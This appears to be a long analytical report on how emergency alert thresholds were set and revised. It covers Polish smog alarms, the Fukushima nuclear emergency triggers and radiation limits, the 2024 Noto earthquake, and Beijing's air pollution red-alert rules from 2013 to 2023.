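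Radio Kraków's *Gdyby w Polsce przyjąć francuskie normy, alarm smogowy trwałby nawet 2 miesiące* reported campaigners' calculation that Polish alarms would last up to two months at the French level. The campaigners were arguing for adopting that level, but a cautious official could use the same figure to oppose it, since people may stop listening to an alarm that runs for weeks. The same dispute arose in Los Angeles in the 1950s over Clarence Mills's proposal.

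Poland's environment ministry first planned to lower the alarm level only to 250. Krakow was already using 150, according to Krakow Post's *Poland debates*. The health minister recommended an alarm level of 80 and an information level of 60. In October 2019 the environment minister set the alarm level at 150 and the information level at 100, half the old values, in Ministerstwo Środowiska's *Rozporządzenie Ministra Środowiska z dnia 8 października 2019 r* (2019).

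A health analysis on the government's site, gov.pl, found that even eliminating all days at 150 would prevent only 12% of the hospital admissions it attributed to PM10. Most of the harm came on days when pollution was bad but below that level. The analysts therefore saw alarms as a way to spur local authorities and residents to act, and expected most of the benefit to come from permanent cuts, especially in household emissions.

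The new levels took effect on October 11, 2019, and in the first weeks there were four days above the information level and one alarm day. But on October 23 the environmental inspectorate, Główny Inspektorat Ochrony Środowiska (2019), noted that the response set out in the air protection program for Silesia, a coal region, did not yet take account of the new values.

Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki had suggested that the alarm level would later fall to 80 micrograms, but five years later it had not. In December 2024 the inspectorate, GIOŚ, still publicly listed a day at 115.8 micrograms as exceeding only the information threshold.

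### Comparing the four

| | Who could hold back | Delay | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago | The intendente | No episode on most qualifying days before 1997 | Alert level added in 1997, PM2.5 episodes after 2015 |
| Mexico City | The regional commission | About 12 hours in May 2019, if the ordinary trigger had applied | Driving limits added in 2016, PM2.5 procedure in 2019 |
| Paris | The national government | Four days after the city's first request in March 2015 | Faster access to strong measures from 2016 |
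| Poland | The ministry that set the level | Seven years with the alarm at 300 | Alarm and information levels halved in 2019 |

These delays are measured differently, so they can't be used to rank the four regimes. The effects of discretion also varied. In Santiago, it let officials ignore most bad days for years, but later compliance was nearly complete under the same discretion. In Paris, it held back a ban that the city wanted, and in Mexico City it was the only legal basis for acting.

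All the revisions made the rules stricter, usually after a public dispute or a bad episode. That is encouraging, but four cases cannot show that alert systems generally tighten. These regimes are well known because newspapers and economists paid attention to them, and a city that quietly raised its thresholds would be less likely to get that attention. Falling pollution also made strict rules less burdensome in Santiago, where PM10 had declined for years.

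The cases also don't show how much elections matter, because the only example here is one refusal in one week. The 17% fall in Santiago is weak evidence of what a Polish alarm would achieve. Santiago's stricter episodes closed factories and banned wood heating, while a Polish alarm depended much more on persuading people to change how they heated their homes.

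## Fukushima and Japan's rebuilt triggers, 2011 to 2026

Japan's law on nuclear accidents left the government much less choice than the Paris rules, which let the ecology minister refuse a driving ban. Parliament passed the Nuclear Emergency Act in 1999, after an uncontrolled chain reaction at a fuel plant in Tokaimura gave two workers fatal doses of radiation. Under the act, the prime minister must declare an emergency "immediately" once the industry minister reports one.

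*Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, by the cabinet's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, describes the act's two triggers. Article 10 covers serious faults, such as losing all alternating current for five minutes while a reactor is running. The plant must notify the industry minister and local governments, and Fukushima's plan set a target of 15 minutes for this. The regulator, at that time the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then judges whether the fault amounts to an emergency, and ministries send staff to a response center near the plant.

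Article 15 covers the emergency itself, for instance when a plant can no longer pump water into a reactor. The prime minister declares the emergency, sends evacuation instructions to local authorities and takes charge of a national headquarters. The declaration was meant to be automatic, but officials made it partly discretionary by writing in the government's manual that the prime minister would make it "if deemed necessary".

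### Two hours and eighteen minutes

At 14:46 on March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant. The tsunami flooded the backup generators about 50 minutes later. The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, sent the Article 10 notice at 15:42, within minutes of losing the generators. At 16:45 TEPCO reported an Article 15 emergency because it might no longer be able to get water into reactors 1 and 2.

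The government declared the emergency at 19:03. An article in the Japan Medical Association's journal, *The Communication of Information Such as Evacuation Orders* (2014), puts this delay of 2 hours and 18 minutes first among the problems it identifies. The table breaks down the delay using times, most of them approximate, from the Investigation Committee's later chapter of the same title.

| Time | Step | Minutes |
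|---|---|---|
| 16:45–17:35 | NISA checks TEPCO's report, and the industry minister, Banri Kaieda, approves a declaration | 50 |
| 17:35–17:42 | Kaieda goes to Prime Minister Naoto Kan | 7 |
| 17:42–18:12 | Kan asks about the reactors and the law | 30 |
| 18:12–18:17 | Kan attends a meeting of party leaders | 5 |
| 18:17–18:30 | Kan approves the declaration | 13 at most |
| 18:30–19:03 | The government issues it | 33 at least |

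Kan asked whether the reactors might explode or melt down, how much power each produced, and what the law required. The officials could not answer many of these questions and had not brought the text of the law with them.

The Investigation Committee concluded in its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) that the declaration should have come before any search for details. Its *Wrap-up and Recommendations* adds that reactor 1 had no cooling at the time and was rapidly getting worse. Parliament's separate inquiry, NAIIC, put more weight on ignorance, finding that Kan "was not fully aware" that the declaration had to come first and that the people around him failed to advise him correctly. Kaieda, at least, should have known better, since NISA had just told him that the prime minister must declare an emergency immediately.

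Kan's questions, the party meeting and his approval took 48 minutes at most. The other 90 minutes passed before the report reached him or after he approved the declaration. A better-briefed prime minister would therefore have shortened the delay by about a third.

The delay probably did little harm to residents. Plant workers did not need a declaration to keep trying to cool the reactors, and forecasts that night showed the wind blowing out to sea. But the delay did hold up the evacuation, which the national government ordered only at 21:23. Those hours might have mattered a great deal if the wind had been blowing inland.

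Reactors 1 and 2 lost alternating current and battery power soon after the tsunami. Under the rule that American plants adopted after Fukushima, a shift manager would have had to declare a General Emergency at about 4 p.m. without asking a minister, three hours before Kan declared an emergency.

### From 2 kilometers to 20

The governor of Fukushima Prefecture, Yuhei Sato, acted before the national government. At 20:50 he asked two towns to evacuate everyone within 2 kilometers of the plant, the distance used in local drills. He had no specific legal power to do this.

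National ministers then widened the zone three times in less than a day. The table shows their reasons and the wind forecasts for the following hours, as given in the Investigation Committee's *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*.

| Order | Reason | Forecast wind |
|---|---|---|
| March 11, 21:23: evacuate to 3 km, stay indoors to 10 km | International guidance used 3 km, and a wider order might jam the roads | Out to sea |
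| March 12, 5:44: evacuate to 10 km | Pressure was rising in reactor 1, and workers had not yet managed to vent it | Out to sea until about noon, then over land |
| March 12, 18:25: evacuate to 20 km | The reactor 1 building had exploded, and nobody knew why | North, then mostly out to sea |
| March 15, 11:00: stay indoors from 20 to 30 km | After more explosions, a large release seemed possible at any moment, and moving another 150,000 people would take days | Southwest, then west to northwest |

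Japan's emergency plans covered only the area within about 10 kilometers, so ministers had to improvise beyond that. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a government advisory body, began updating the planning guidelines in 2006 to match new international standards. According to NAIIC, the commission worried that new precautions would alarm residents who had heard for years that nuclear power was safe. The revision was unfinished when the tsunami struck.

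The evacuation was dangerous. About 146,500 people left under government orders, and NAIIC counted 60 hospital and nursing-home patients who died in March from complications of the move. At Futaba Hospital, 209 patients who could walk left by bus on March 12, and the town assumed the building was empty. About 130 patients were still inside, many of them bedridden. Soldiers reached them at 4 a.m. on March 14 with ordinary buses, and the prefecture sent that group to a high school gymnasium. The order to leave was reasonable, but nobody had a workable plan for moving patients who could not sit up.

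### The forecast nobody used

Japan planned to choose evacuation areas using a computer system called SPEEDI. Instruments at the plant would supply data on the radioactive release, and SPEEDI would combine this with the weather to map expected doses. Officials would then protect the places with the highest expected doses.

The data never arrived, because a device that relayed it was in a building without an emergency generator. Technicians had tried to connect the device to a backup battery in November 2010, but the cable was too short, and TEPCO had not sent anyone back. The battery would have lasted only about two hours anyway, and the government's data line also failed that afternoon.

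SPEEDI's operators instead assumed a release of one becquerel an hour. The resulting maps showed where radioactive material would drift but not how large the doses would be. They went out every hour, but no agency used them to plan the evacuation. Officials from the education ministry, which was responsible for SPEEDI, were not at the meetings where ministers chose the zones.

The two inquiries disagree about whether this was a mistake. NAIIC judged that the maps were not "accurate or reliable enough" for drawing evacuation zones without data on the release. The Investigation Committee thought that towns and residents could still have used them to choose a better time or direction to leave. Both seem right, because choosing an evacuation route requires less information than drawing a zone boundary. On March 15 many people from Minamisoma went northwest to Iitate and Kawamata, and Namie moved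 its residents to Nihonmatsu. Those who left at around 3 p.m. probably traveled in the same direction as the radioactive plume, which the maps would have shown them.

Measurements could not fill the gap. Only one of the prefecture's 24 fixed monitoring posts still worked. Mobile posts were useless until March 15 because the telephone network was down, and the prefecture's monitoring vehicle had no fuel. The crew of a military helicopter sent to collect a measuring team from a sports park found nobody there and left before the team arrived.

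On the evening of March 15, a monitoring car in Namie, outside the evacuation zone, recorded 330 microsieverts (0.33 millisieverts) an hour. If that rate held, a person outdoors would receive 20 millisieverts in two and a half days. On March 23 the Nuclear Safety Commission worked backward from the few available measurements and estimated high thyroid doses for infants outside the zone. Kan's advisers objected that the estimates assumed children were outdoors around the clock, and the government ordered thyroid checks instead of a wider evacuation. It did not order the people of Iitate and other contaminated areas to leave until April 22.

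This month-long delay was harder to defend than the 138 minutes on the first day. By then officials had measurements, and conditions at the reactors were no longer changing by the hour, but officials had no rule that tied a reading on the ground to an evacuation order.

### The limits that moved

While all this was happening, the authorities changed several radiation limits.

| Limit | Before | In 2011 | Later |
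|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency workers' total dose | 100 mSv | 250 mSv from March 14 | Back to 100 for nearly all workers in December 2011; 250 for severe accidents since April 2016 |
| Contamination requiring a full wash, in counts per minute | 13,000 | 100,000 from March 14 | 40,000 under the 2013 rules, falling to 13,000 after a month |
| Schoolyards | No accident limit | 3.8 microsieverts an hour, based on 20 mSv a year, from April 19 | Target of 1 mSv a year at school from May 27 |
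| Cesium in most foods, in becquerels per kilogram | 370 for imports, none for Japanese food | 500 from March 17 | 100 from April 2012 |

The health ministry raised the workers' radiation dose limit so that work on the reactors could continue. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most governments follow, allowed 500 or even 1,000 mSv for urgent rescue work. On March 17, Goshi Hosono, an adviser to Prime Minister Naoto Kan, proposed raising the limit to 500 mSv because high radiation had stopped helicopters from dropping water on the plant the day before. The defense minister and the minister responsible for the police, whose personnel would be among those exposed, opposed the proposal or urged caution, and Kan rejected it.

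Raising the limit to 250 millisieverts looks like a justified adaptation, because it stayed within international advice, the alternative might have been to abandon the reactors, and the government refused to raise the limit further. The health ministry (MHLW) withdrew the higher limit for new workers and later abolished it altogether.

TEPCO enforced the limit badly, though. Six workers exceeded 250 mSv, and one received 678 mSv, including 590 from radioactive material inside the body. Four of the six had worn dust masks that could not stop radioactive iodine. From mid-March until the end of the month, only the leader of each work group wore an alarm dosimeter, and the company applied the leader's reading to everyone in the group. Another 950 dosimeters from other power plants lay unused, mostly because they lacked the right chargers or alarm-setting devices.

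Kumai reported in *Nuclear watchdog proposes raising maximum radiation dose to 250 millisieverts* that the government's Radiation Council supported a permanent limit of 250 mSv for future emergencies in July 2015. A permanent limit means the next government will not have to choose one during a meltdown. According to JAIF, an industry association, the council assumed that workers would have proper training. During the public consultation, one commenter pointed out that the workers who had exceeded 250 mSv were key people in the response. The health ministry (MHLW) replied in *Opinions on the Draft Ministerial Ordinance to Revise Part of the Ordinance* that properly worn masks would have kept them below the limit. That is probably true of most of them, since even the worst affected had external doses of only about 110 mSv.

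The prefecture measured radioactive material on evacuees' skin and clothing, and anyone above the written screening level of 40 becquerels per square centimeter had to wash. The prefecture's meters had a window of 20 square centimeters. Half of the rays went away from the meter, and the meter detected 58% of those that reached it. Multiplying by 60 to convert seconds to minutes, the expected reading at the screening level was 40 × 20 × 0.5 × 0.58 × 60, or about 13,900 counts a minute, which officials rounded down to 13,000.

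An expert at the government's local headquarters had a smaller, less sensitive meter that showed about 6,000 for the same contamination. The headquarters used that figure in its March 13 instruction. As with air quality indexes, people needed to know which scale the number was on to interpret it. The instruction never reached the prefecture's screening team, so the confusion did no damage in this case.

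Radiation experts who had come to help that day argued for 100,000. Hot water was scarce, and making people shower in freezing weather could do more harm than the contamination. The new level was still well below the level in an International Atomic Energy Agency manual. Supporters also pointed out that 100,000 was the highest reading the meters could show. This was a poor reason, since American plants had repeatedly got into trouble for setting thresholds their monitors could not display.

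On March 14, the Nuclear Safety Commission advised the prefecture to keep its screening level at 13,000. If all of that reading came from iodine inside the body, it would correspond to an infant thyroid dose of 100 mSv, the threshold for giving out iodine tablets. The prefecture raised the level anyway, but continued to wipe down people whose readings fell between the old and new levels. Five days later, the commission changed its advice after a radiation institute explained that high background radiation was making screening difficult.

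Raising the level for showers made sense because water was short, but the old level was also used to decide who needed tablets, and officials raised it for that purpose too. People with readings between 13,000 and 100,000 might have needed tablets even if they did not need a shower. The commission had recommended tablets for anyone above 10,000, but its fax was lost inside the industry ministry's emergency center. The Investigation Committee also criticized the national order of March 20 for failing to specify any cleaning for people below 100,000, and some screening sites did not clean them at all.

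The town of Miharu gave its residents iodine tablets on March 15. A prefectural official told the town to stop and take the tablets back because the national government had not ordered their use, but the town refused. Thyroid checks on children in three other municipalities at the end of March found nobody above the screening level. That is reassuring, although by then about three-quarters of any iodine-131 they had taken in during mid-March would have decayed or left the body.

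The education ministry based its trigger for limiting outdoor activities at schools on a dose of 20 mSv a year, the top of the ICRP's range of 1 to 20 for people living with contamination after an accident. It assumed that a child spent 8 hours a day outdoors and 16 in a wooden building, where the dose rate was 40% of that outside. At 3.8 microsieverts an hour outdoors, this gives 3.8 × (8 + 16 × 0.4) × 365, or just under 20 mSv a year. Schools at or above 3.8 microsieverts an hour had to limit outdoor activities to about an hour a day, and the rest could carry on as usual.

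Toshiso Kosako, a radiation specialist whom Kan had chosen as an adviser, resigned at the end of April and objected in particular to using 20 mSv for schoolchildren. Facts and Details' *Japanese Government's Handling of the Tsunami and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* quotes a statement in which he said the government had "belittled laws".

The ministry could reasonably answer that children would not receive the full 20 mSv, and it later estimated a dose of at most about 10 mSv under typical living conditions. Closing schools across the prefecture would also have hurt children. But children are generally more sensitive to radiation than adults, and the rule gave schools below 3.8 microsieverts per hour no reason to act. On May 27, after protests by parents, the ministry set a target of 1 mSv a year at school and offered to pay for removing contaminated topsoil.

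The original rule is the hardest of the four changes to justify because such a simple measure was available. The ministry appears to have looked for the highest figure it could defend and then treated it as the line between safe and unsafe. For evacuation, however, the same 20 mSv was stricter than Japan's earlier guide, which had recommended evacuation from 50 mSv. The villages that left in April under the new threshold still had less protection than the law eventually gave people around Chernobyl.

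Japan had limited cesium in imported food since Chernobyl but had no limit for domestic food. The agriculture ministry was already pressing the health ministry to set one when high contamination turned up in plants in Fukushima on March 15. The first domestic limit, 500 becquerels per kilogram for vegetables, grain, meat and fish, was looser than the limit for imports.

Japan's limit on cesium in rice was sound, but the method of enforcing it let some rice over the limit through. Officials assumed that rice would contain a tenth as much cesium as the soil, so they banned planting where the soil held more than 5,000 becquerels per kilogram. The one-tenth figure came from 564 earlier samples, about 90% of which had shown a lower ratio. Roughly one in ten permitted fields with soil close to the maximum could therefore produce rice above the limit of 500 becquerels per kilogram. Two rounds of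 testing in 2011 found no rice above that limit. On November 16, some turned up from a field in Fukushima City that neither round had sampled, and the prefecture had to check the harvests of more than 23,000 farmers.

In April 2012 the health ministry cut the general limit for radioactive cesium in food to 100 becquerels per kilogram, with limits of 50 for milk and baby food and 10 for drinking water. It based the new limits on a yearly dose from food of 1 mSv instead of 5. The Radiation Council accepted them but doubted that milk and baby food needed a stricter limit, since the general limit already took children into account. Farmers and fishing crews worried about losing more sales.

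Public distrust influenced this decision, as it had in the Soviet republics after Chernobyl, but lowering the limit was easier to defend than resettling villages. Most food was already well below 100, so the cut cost consumers and many farmers little, though it kept some fish and wild mushrooms off the market. An emergency limit also stops being an emergency limit if it stays in force for years, and a government that wants people to accept such limits in future needs to show that it will withdraw them.

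### A scheme without forecasts

Japan abolished NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission in September 2012 and gave their main tasks to the new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA adopted new emergency guidelines that October and added detailed triggers in February 2013. The triggers use emergency action levels, the approach American regulators developed after Three Mile Island, so that people near a plant can leave before it releases radioactive material.

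| Class | Example of a trigger | Up to about 5 km | About 5 to 30 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Very strong earthquake in the plant's home town | Prepare to move people who need the most time | |
| Site Area Emergency (Article 10) | Prolonged loss of all alternating current | Move those people; everyone else prepares | Prepare to stay indoors |
| General Emergency (Article 15) | No way to cool a running reactor | Everyone leaves | Everyone stays indoors |

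After a release, officials act on radiation levels measured on the ground. At 500 microsieverts an hour, they must identify the affected area and start moving people within hours. At 20 microsieverts an hour, they have a day to identify the area and about a week to move people, and residents must stop eating local produce. A person who stayed outdoors would receive 20 millisieverts in 40 hours at the higher level and in six weeks at the lower one.

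The reading of 330 in Namie on March 15, 2011, falls between the two thresholds. Under the new rules, people there would have had to leave within about a week. Iitate's residents waited more than a month for the order in 2011, so the new scheme fixes the worst delay of the accident. It also takes the decision away from ministers, who in 2011 argued over evacuation radii in the prime minister's office.

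In 2014 the NRA decided to stop using SPEEDI forecasts for evacuation decisions, because nobody can reliably predict when a damaged reactor will release radioactive material or how much. Prefectures near nuclear plants objected, and in 2016 the government let them use such forecasts on their own responsibility. The NRA's position is sound for drawing zones, but people between 5 and 30 kilometers from a plant now wait indoors until a monitor shows that the plume has reached them. They then leave with less information about the wind than SPEEDI could have given in 2011.

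The scheme also required evacuation plans for many more people, because tripling the planning distance to 30 kilometers made the area about nine times as large. Sekiya (2026), in *Risk Communication for Radiation Hazards*, part of a ten-year review of the accident, discusses these wide-area plans and ends with a section on the "re-emergence of the safety myth", the old belief that a serious accident will not happen.

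### Noto, January 2024

On January 1, 2024, an earthquake of magnitude 7.6 struck the Noto Peninsula on the Sea of Japan coast. The town of Shika, which has a nuclear plant with two reactors, recorded the top level on Japan's scale of shaking. This met the condition for an Alert, which the authorities declared that afternoon. Both reactors had been shut down since 2011, and the plant released no radiation.

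The earthquake still damaged most of what the emergency scheme depends on. Up to 18 of the roughly 120 monitoring posts within 30 kilometers stopped sending data, mainly north of the plant, where the shaking did the most damage. Seven of the 11 main roads in the local evacuation plan were closed. Landslides cut off communities, and thousands of houses on the peninsula collapsed or became too dangerous to enter while aftershocks continued.

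Each of these failures breaks a different part of the trigger. If a monitoring post sends no data, nobody can see that the radiation there has reached 500, and residents may wait for an order that does not come. If the roads are closed, people cannot obey an order to leave. A family whose house has collapsed cannot follow an instruction to stay indoors. Japan lost a much smaller share of its posts than in 2011, when 23 of 24 failed, but the losses were again concentrated where the natural disaster was worst.

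For the monitoring posts, the NRA turned to backup communications, portable monitors, and measurements from aircraft and drones. These are good remedies if they arrive quickly. Given the lack of fuel and the missed helicopter in 2011, it seems wise to test them with roads and telephones also out of action.

The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, saw no need to rewrite the basic guidelines on sheltering. In 2024 the agency set up a team to study how long people should stay indoors and when they could stop. Its report, completed in spring 2025, used three days as a guide. Officials would then decide whether people could stay indoors longer, depending on supplies and conditions. Residents could go out briefly for food, medicine or other necessities.

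Those changes help people who have a usable house and a few days' food. They also correct a failure of 2011, when the order to stay indoors between 20 and 30 kilometers from the plant lasted for weeks while supplies ran out. But the team excluded collapsed houses and blocked roads from its study, because the NRA considers them part of general disaster planning, which is the job of the Cabinet Office and local governments. That is partly reasonable, since a nuclear regulator cannot strengthen houses or rebuild coastal roads. However, the NRA writes the instruction to go indoors, and the earthquakes most likely to trigger that instruction are also the most likely to destroy houses.

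## Beijing's red alert and China's alert system, 2013 to 2026

Under Beijing's smog alert plan of October 2013, officials chose one of four colors according to how bad they expected the air to get and for how long. *Beijing to ban half of private cars on high-pollution days* (Zheng, 2013) quotes Fang Li, a spokesman for the city's environmental bureau, promising predictions "as accurate as the weather forecast". By contrast, Japan's nuclear regulator stopped using forecasts in 2014 to decide who should evacuate.

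A red alert, the highest level, at first required a forecast AQI above 300 for three days in a row. Beijing had 45 days of severe pollution in 2014 but no red alert. In March 2015 the city therefore lowered the AQI threshold to 200 and required the forecast to stay above it for more than three days. *New emergency smog plan for capital* (Zheng, 2015) reports that Zhang Dawei, the head of the city's monitoring center, expected two or three red alerts a year, lasting about ten days in total.

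On the Chinese scale of the time, an AQI of 200 meant a daily average of 150 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre. Under the 2015 plan, the four alert levels differed only in how long the AQI was likely to stay above 200, so a day at 210 counted as much as a day at 500.

The forecasts and school measures in the table come from the Beijing Municipal Education Commission's plan for the city's schools, *北京市教育委员会空气重污染应急预案*. The other measures come from a slightly later version of the city plan, translated in The Beijinger's *Changes to Beijing’s Emergency Air Pollution Response System Due Dec 15*.

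| Level | Forecast above 200 (2015) | Schools (2015) | Main compulsory measures (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 day | Younger children spend less time outdoors | None |
| Yellow | 2 days | No outdoor sports | Extra street cleaning; no demolition or outdoor spray painting |
| Orange | 3 days | No outdoor activities | Listed factories stop; gravel and waste trucks stay off the roads |
| Red | More than 3 days | Classes stop and children study at home | As for orange, and most cars may drive only on alternate days |

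### Two smogs, a week apart

On November 27, 2015, forecasters expected smog over Beijing to clear by November 29, and the city issued a yellow alert. But the heavy smog continued on November 29. *Blue skies return to Beijing but there are questions to be answered* (Wu and Wang, 2015) reports that forecasters then expected two more days of it, so the city raised the alert to orange. The AQI then rose above 500 for two days. The city let the alert end on December 1 without issuing a red alert.

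President Xi Jinping was at the Paris climate conference that week, and Chinese internet users complained of hypocrisy. The Diplomat's *Red Alert* quoted Zhang Kai of Greenpeace as saying that Beijing had consistently passed the red threshold for two years without a red alert. His claim was too broad, since the threshold had been 300 until March, but it was fair to ask why there had been no red alert the previous week.

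Officials said in Huanqiu's *北京今日严重污染 专家:“霾层”照片系伪造* that they had expected a weak cold front to interrupt the smog. PM2.5 did fall from the afternoon of November 29 until early the next morning, so the smog never lasted 72 hours without a break. But the official daily averages, which The Beijinger later checked, were above 200 on all four days from November 27 to 30. Whether officials broke their own rule depends on whether a few cleaner hours restart the 72-hour count.

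On December 5 the national environment ministry publicly told Beijing and other local governments to review how they had handled the smog. According to *Beijing issues first smog red alert for 2016* (Ma, 2016), the minister, Chen Jining, added that "central leaders" were watching. That afternoon the city announced an orange alert for a new spell of smog, to start at midnight on December 7. At 6 p.m. on December 7 it announced its first red alert, to run from 7 a.m. the next day until noon on December 10.

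Fortune (2015) reported that PM2.5 stood at 208 micrograms at the time, compared with 666 the week before. Officials agreed that the new smog would be less severe but expected it to last longer and cover a wider area, according to *Children, elderly and sick people are most vulnerable to harm* (Wang and Zheng, 2015).

When officials announced the red alert, they expected only 66 more hours of smog, short of the required 72. They met the requirement by counting from the start of the orange alert, which brought the total to 84 hours. The plan also required 24 hours' notice, but they gave 13. They defended the short notice by saying they had announced the orange alert 31 hours ahead, so factories and schools already had time to prepare.

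Both readings are defensible, but officials read the same plan strictly in November and loosely in December, after the ministry's rebuke. Ma thinks their earlier hesitation was understandable. A red alert creates a lot of work for the transport and education departments, and when a forecast is uncertain, officials are tempted to wait for wind to clear the smog.

Nobody published a good estimate of what the red alert cost. Economists interviewed by Cendrowski (2015) for *Beijing Goes All Out to Fight Latest Smog Spell* had no figure ready. Earlier that year, the authorities had ordered 10,000 businesses in the surrounding provinces to close for more than a week for a military parade, which one economist estimated cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The red alert lasted only 53 hours, so it probably cost industry much less. But it also closed schools, leaving parents one night to find childcare,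 and took about half of the city's cars off the road each day.

The alert probably helped somewhat. *Significant benefits of pollution alerts for cleaner air and better health* (Dai, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that put the reduction in PM2.5 at 10% to 20%. Beijing issued a second red alert for December 19 to 22, this time announcing it while the sky was still blue.

### The rule change of February 2016

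Two months later the city announced new criteria for red alerts. According to China Daily's *Beijing to raise threshold for issuing air pollution 'red alerts'* (2016), the old rule required a forecast AQI above 200 for at least three days. From the end of March, a red alert would require a forecast above 500 for one day, above 300 for two days in a row, or above 200 for four days.

Suppose forecasters expect daily values of 230, 260, 240 and 120. The old rule gives a red alert because three days are above 200. The new rule does not, because only three days are above 200 and none is above 300. If forecasters instead expect 180, 320, 340 and 160, the old rule gives only a yellow alert because just two days are above 200, but the new rule gives a red alert because both of those days are above 300.

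The change removed red alerts for long spells of moderately bad smog and added some for short, intense ones. It would also have prevented the first red alert, because that smog was expected to last three and a half days, with only one day above 300 in the December 8 forecast.

The timing suggests that officials were weakening an unpopular rule. The planners, or the people above them, probably disliked the closures more than they had expected to, rather than miscalculating how often the rule would close the city. The two alerts in December had lasted about six days in total, within the ten days a year that Zhang Dawei had predicted.

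The official reason was that Beijing and its neighbors needed a common standard. In Tianjin and Hebei, a red alert had required an AQI above 500 for at least a day. The new criteria applied to Beijing, Tianjin and four cities in Hebei, so they were much stricter for most of the places they covered. Smog drifts across these borders, and Ma reports that local leaders had been reluctant to act because they feared their neighbors would not.

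The new rule also matched the health risk better. Under the 2015 plan, three days at an air quality index of 210 would close schools but two days at 400 would not, which is hard to justify on health grounds.

Beijing did not have to give up its own threshold, since the region could have adopted it. But that would probably have stopped Hebei's steelworks for much of the winter, and the province would have fought it. The most likely explanation is a compromise that also happened to suit officials in Beijing. The change gave residents of the capital less protection from their own city's emissions but more from Hebei's.

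### A harder threshold and more cars, 2016 to 2018

In November 2016 Beijing changed the rule again. China Daily's *Beijing updates air pollution alert system* reported that an AQI of 500 would trigger a red alert. Caixin, in *Beijing Sets New Rules to Automatically Trigger 'Red' Smog Warnings* (2016), interpreted the change as an attempt to calm public criticism.

The change also made red alerts harder to trigger, which drew less notice. Under the February criteria, a forecast of four days with an AQI above 200 or two days above 300 was enough. The November plan required both in the same forecast, unless the AQI was expected to pass 500. It also required at least one day above 300 for an orange alert. The Beijinger pointed out that four days at 299 would now bring only a yellow alert, two levels below the red alert they would have brought under the February criteria.

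Restrictions on drivers at the upper alert levels became tougher. At red, cars built to China's two oldest emission standards could not drive, and newer ones could drive only on alternate days. At orange, the old cars could not drive during weekday rush hours. These cars made up 8% of the city's vehicles but produced an estimated 30% of vehicle emissions. From February 2017 the city also banned them from most of its urban area on every working day, whether or not an alert was in force. The emergency measure thus became permanent, as Los Angeles's ban on backyard incinerators had in 1958.

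According to Zhejiang Online, listed factories now had to stop only the processes that polluted the air. Schools could teach flexibly instead of closing. All the compulsory measures applied only to the extent that the city could still function normally, so officials could avoid enforcing almost any of them.

Despite the higher threshold, Beijing issued a red alert on December 15, 2016, the day the plan took effect. The sky was still clear when residents got text messages warning of smog over the next five days. By then the environment ministry was sending cities "alert notes" with a shared forecast and asking them to plan for the worst case in it. A few days earlier, 42 cities had declared alerts based on these notes. The notes probably did more to get alerts declared than any change in the threshold, because a mayor who waited for wind to clear the smog would now be ignoring the ministry's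 forecast.

The Beijing Municipal Government's *Heavy Air Pollution Contingency Plan of Beijing Municipality* (2018) dropped the blue alert level, leaving three. It kept the criteria for red almost unchanged. An orange alert again required only three days with an air quality index above 200, which closed the loophole The Beijinger had described. The oldest cars now had to stay off the roads throughout an orange alert.

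Under the 2018 plan, the director of the city's smog office can approve a yellow alert alone, but orange and red alerts need the joint approval of two senior officials, one of whom is normally the executive vice mayor. The city gives 24 hours' notice "in principle". It lifts an alert once pollution has fallen below the threshold, or is forecast to, provided forecasters expect it to stay there for more than 36 hours. Under that rule, the cleaner night of November 29, 2015, would not have ended an alert.

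### Lower thresholds in 2023

Beijing had three days of heavy pollution in 2022, down from 58 in 2013, according to the Beijing Municipal Ecology and Environment Bureau's *《北京市空气重污染应急预案（2023年修订）》（征求意见稿）的修订说明* (2023), which explains a draft revision of the city's emergency plan for heavy air pollution. In November 2022, 15 national ministries and agencies ordered new alert thresholds for the most polluted regions, and the draft applied them to Beijing.

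Under the draft, an AQI above 150 would count toward an alert for the first time. One day above 200, or two above 150, would bring a yellow alert. Two days above 200, or three above 150, would bring an orange one. Red would require three days above 200, including at least one above 300. The draft dropped the separate trigger at 500.

The table applies each version's test for red to six invented forecasts, including the two above.

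| Forecast daily AQI | March 2015 | February 2016 | November 2016 and 2018 | 2023 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230, 260, 240, 120 | Red | No | No | No |
| 180, 320, 340, 160 | No | Red | No | No |
| 250, 250, 250, 250 | Red | Red | No | No |
| 220, 310, 240, 120 | Red | No | No | Red |
| 150, 510, 140, 100 | No | Red | Red | No |
| 220, 310, 330, 230 | Red | Red | Red | Red |

The 2023 criteria are stricter than the 2018 criteria for most forecasts, but a single day of extreme pollution no longer triggers a red alert. Such days were already rare, and a separate plan covers dust storms, their most likely cause.

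Stricter thresholds had become less disruptive because the air was cleaner and pollution reached each one on fewer days. The city also narrowed the response. Factories with the best environmental rating could choose their own cuts, so firms that invested in filters had less to fear from an alert. A "white list" protected businesses that supplied essential goods or belonged to industries the state considered strategic.

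Beijing released the final plan on October 25, 2023, and declared an orange alert under it five days later (Du, 2023, *Beijing issues orange alert for pollution from Oct 30 through Nov 2*). Forecasters expected only moderate pollution, an air quality index of 151 to 200, which did not count toward an alert under the 2018 plan. In December, Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei, declared a red alert when it expected moderate to severe pollution (Zhang, 2023, *Highest alert for air pollution issued for Hebei capital*).

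The March 2026 change to the "good" band of China's air quality index makes alerts stricter only if the concentrations that correspond to index values of 150, 200 and 300 also fall.

### Tangshan, March 2021

Tangshan, about 150 kilometers from Beijing, made 144 million tons of steel in 2020, more than all of India. On March 8, 2021, during the annual session of China's legislature, the city declared a second-level alert and told its steelworks to cut production. Three days later the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, arrived with inspectors and found four mills running at high rates and keeping false production records, according to Horwitz and Zhang (2021) in *China environment minister urges crackdown on steel mills' illegal production*. SMM's *Chinas environmental body urges stricter enforcements of emergency emission reduction measures* reports that some of the mills had warned each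 other about the inspection and deleted records.

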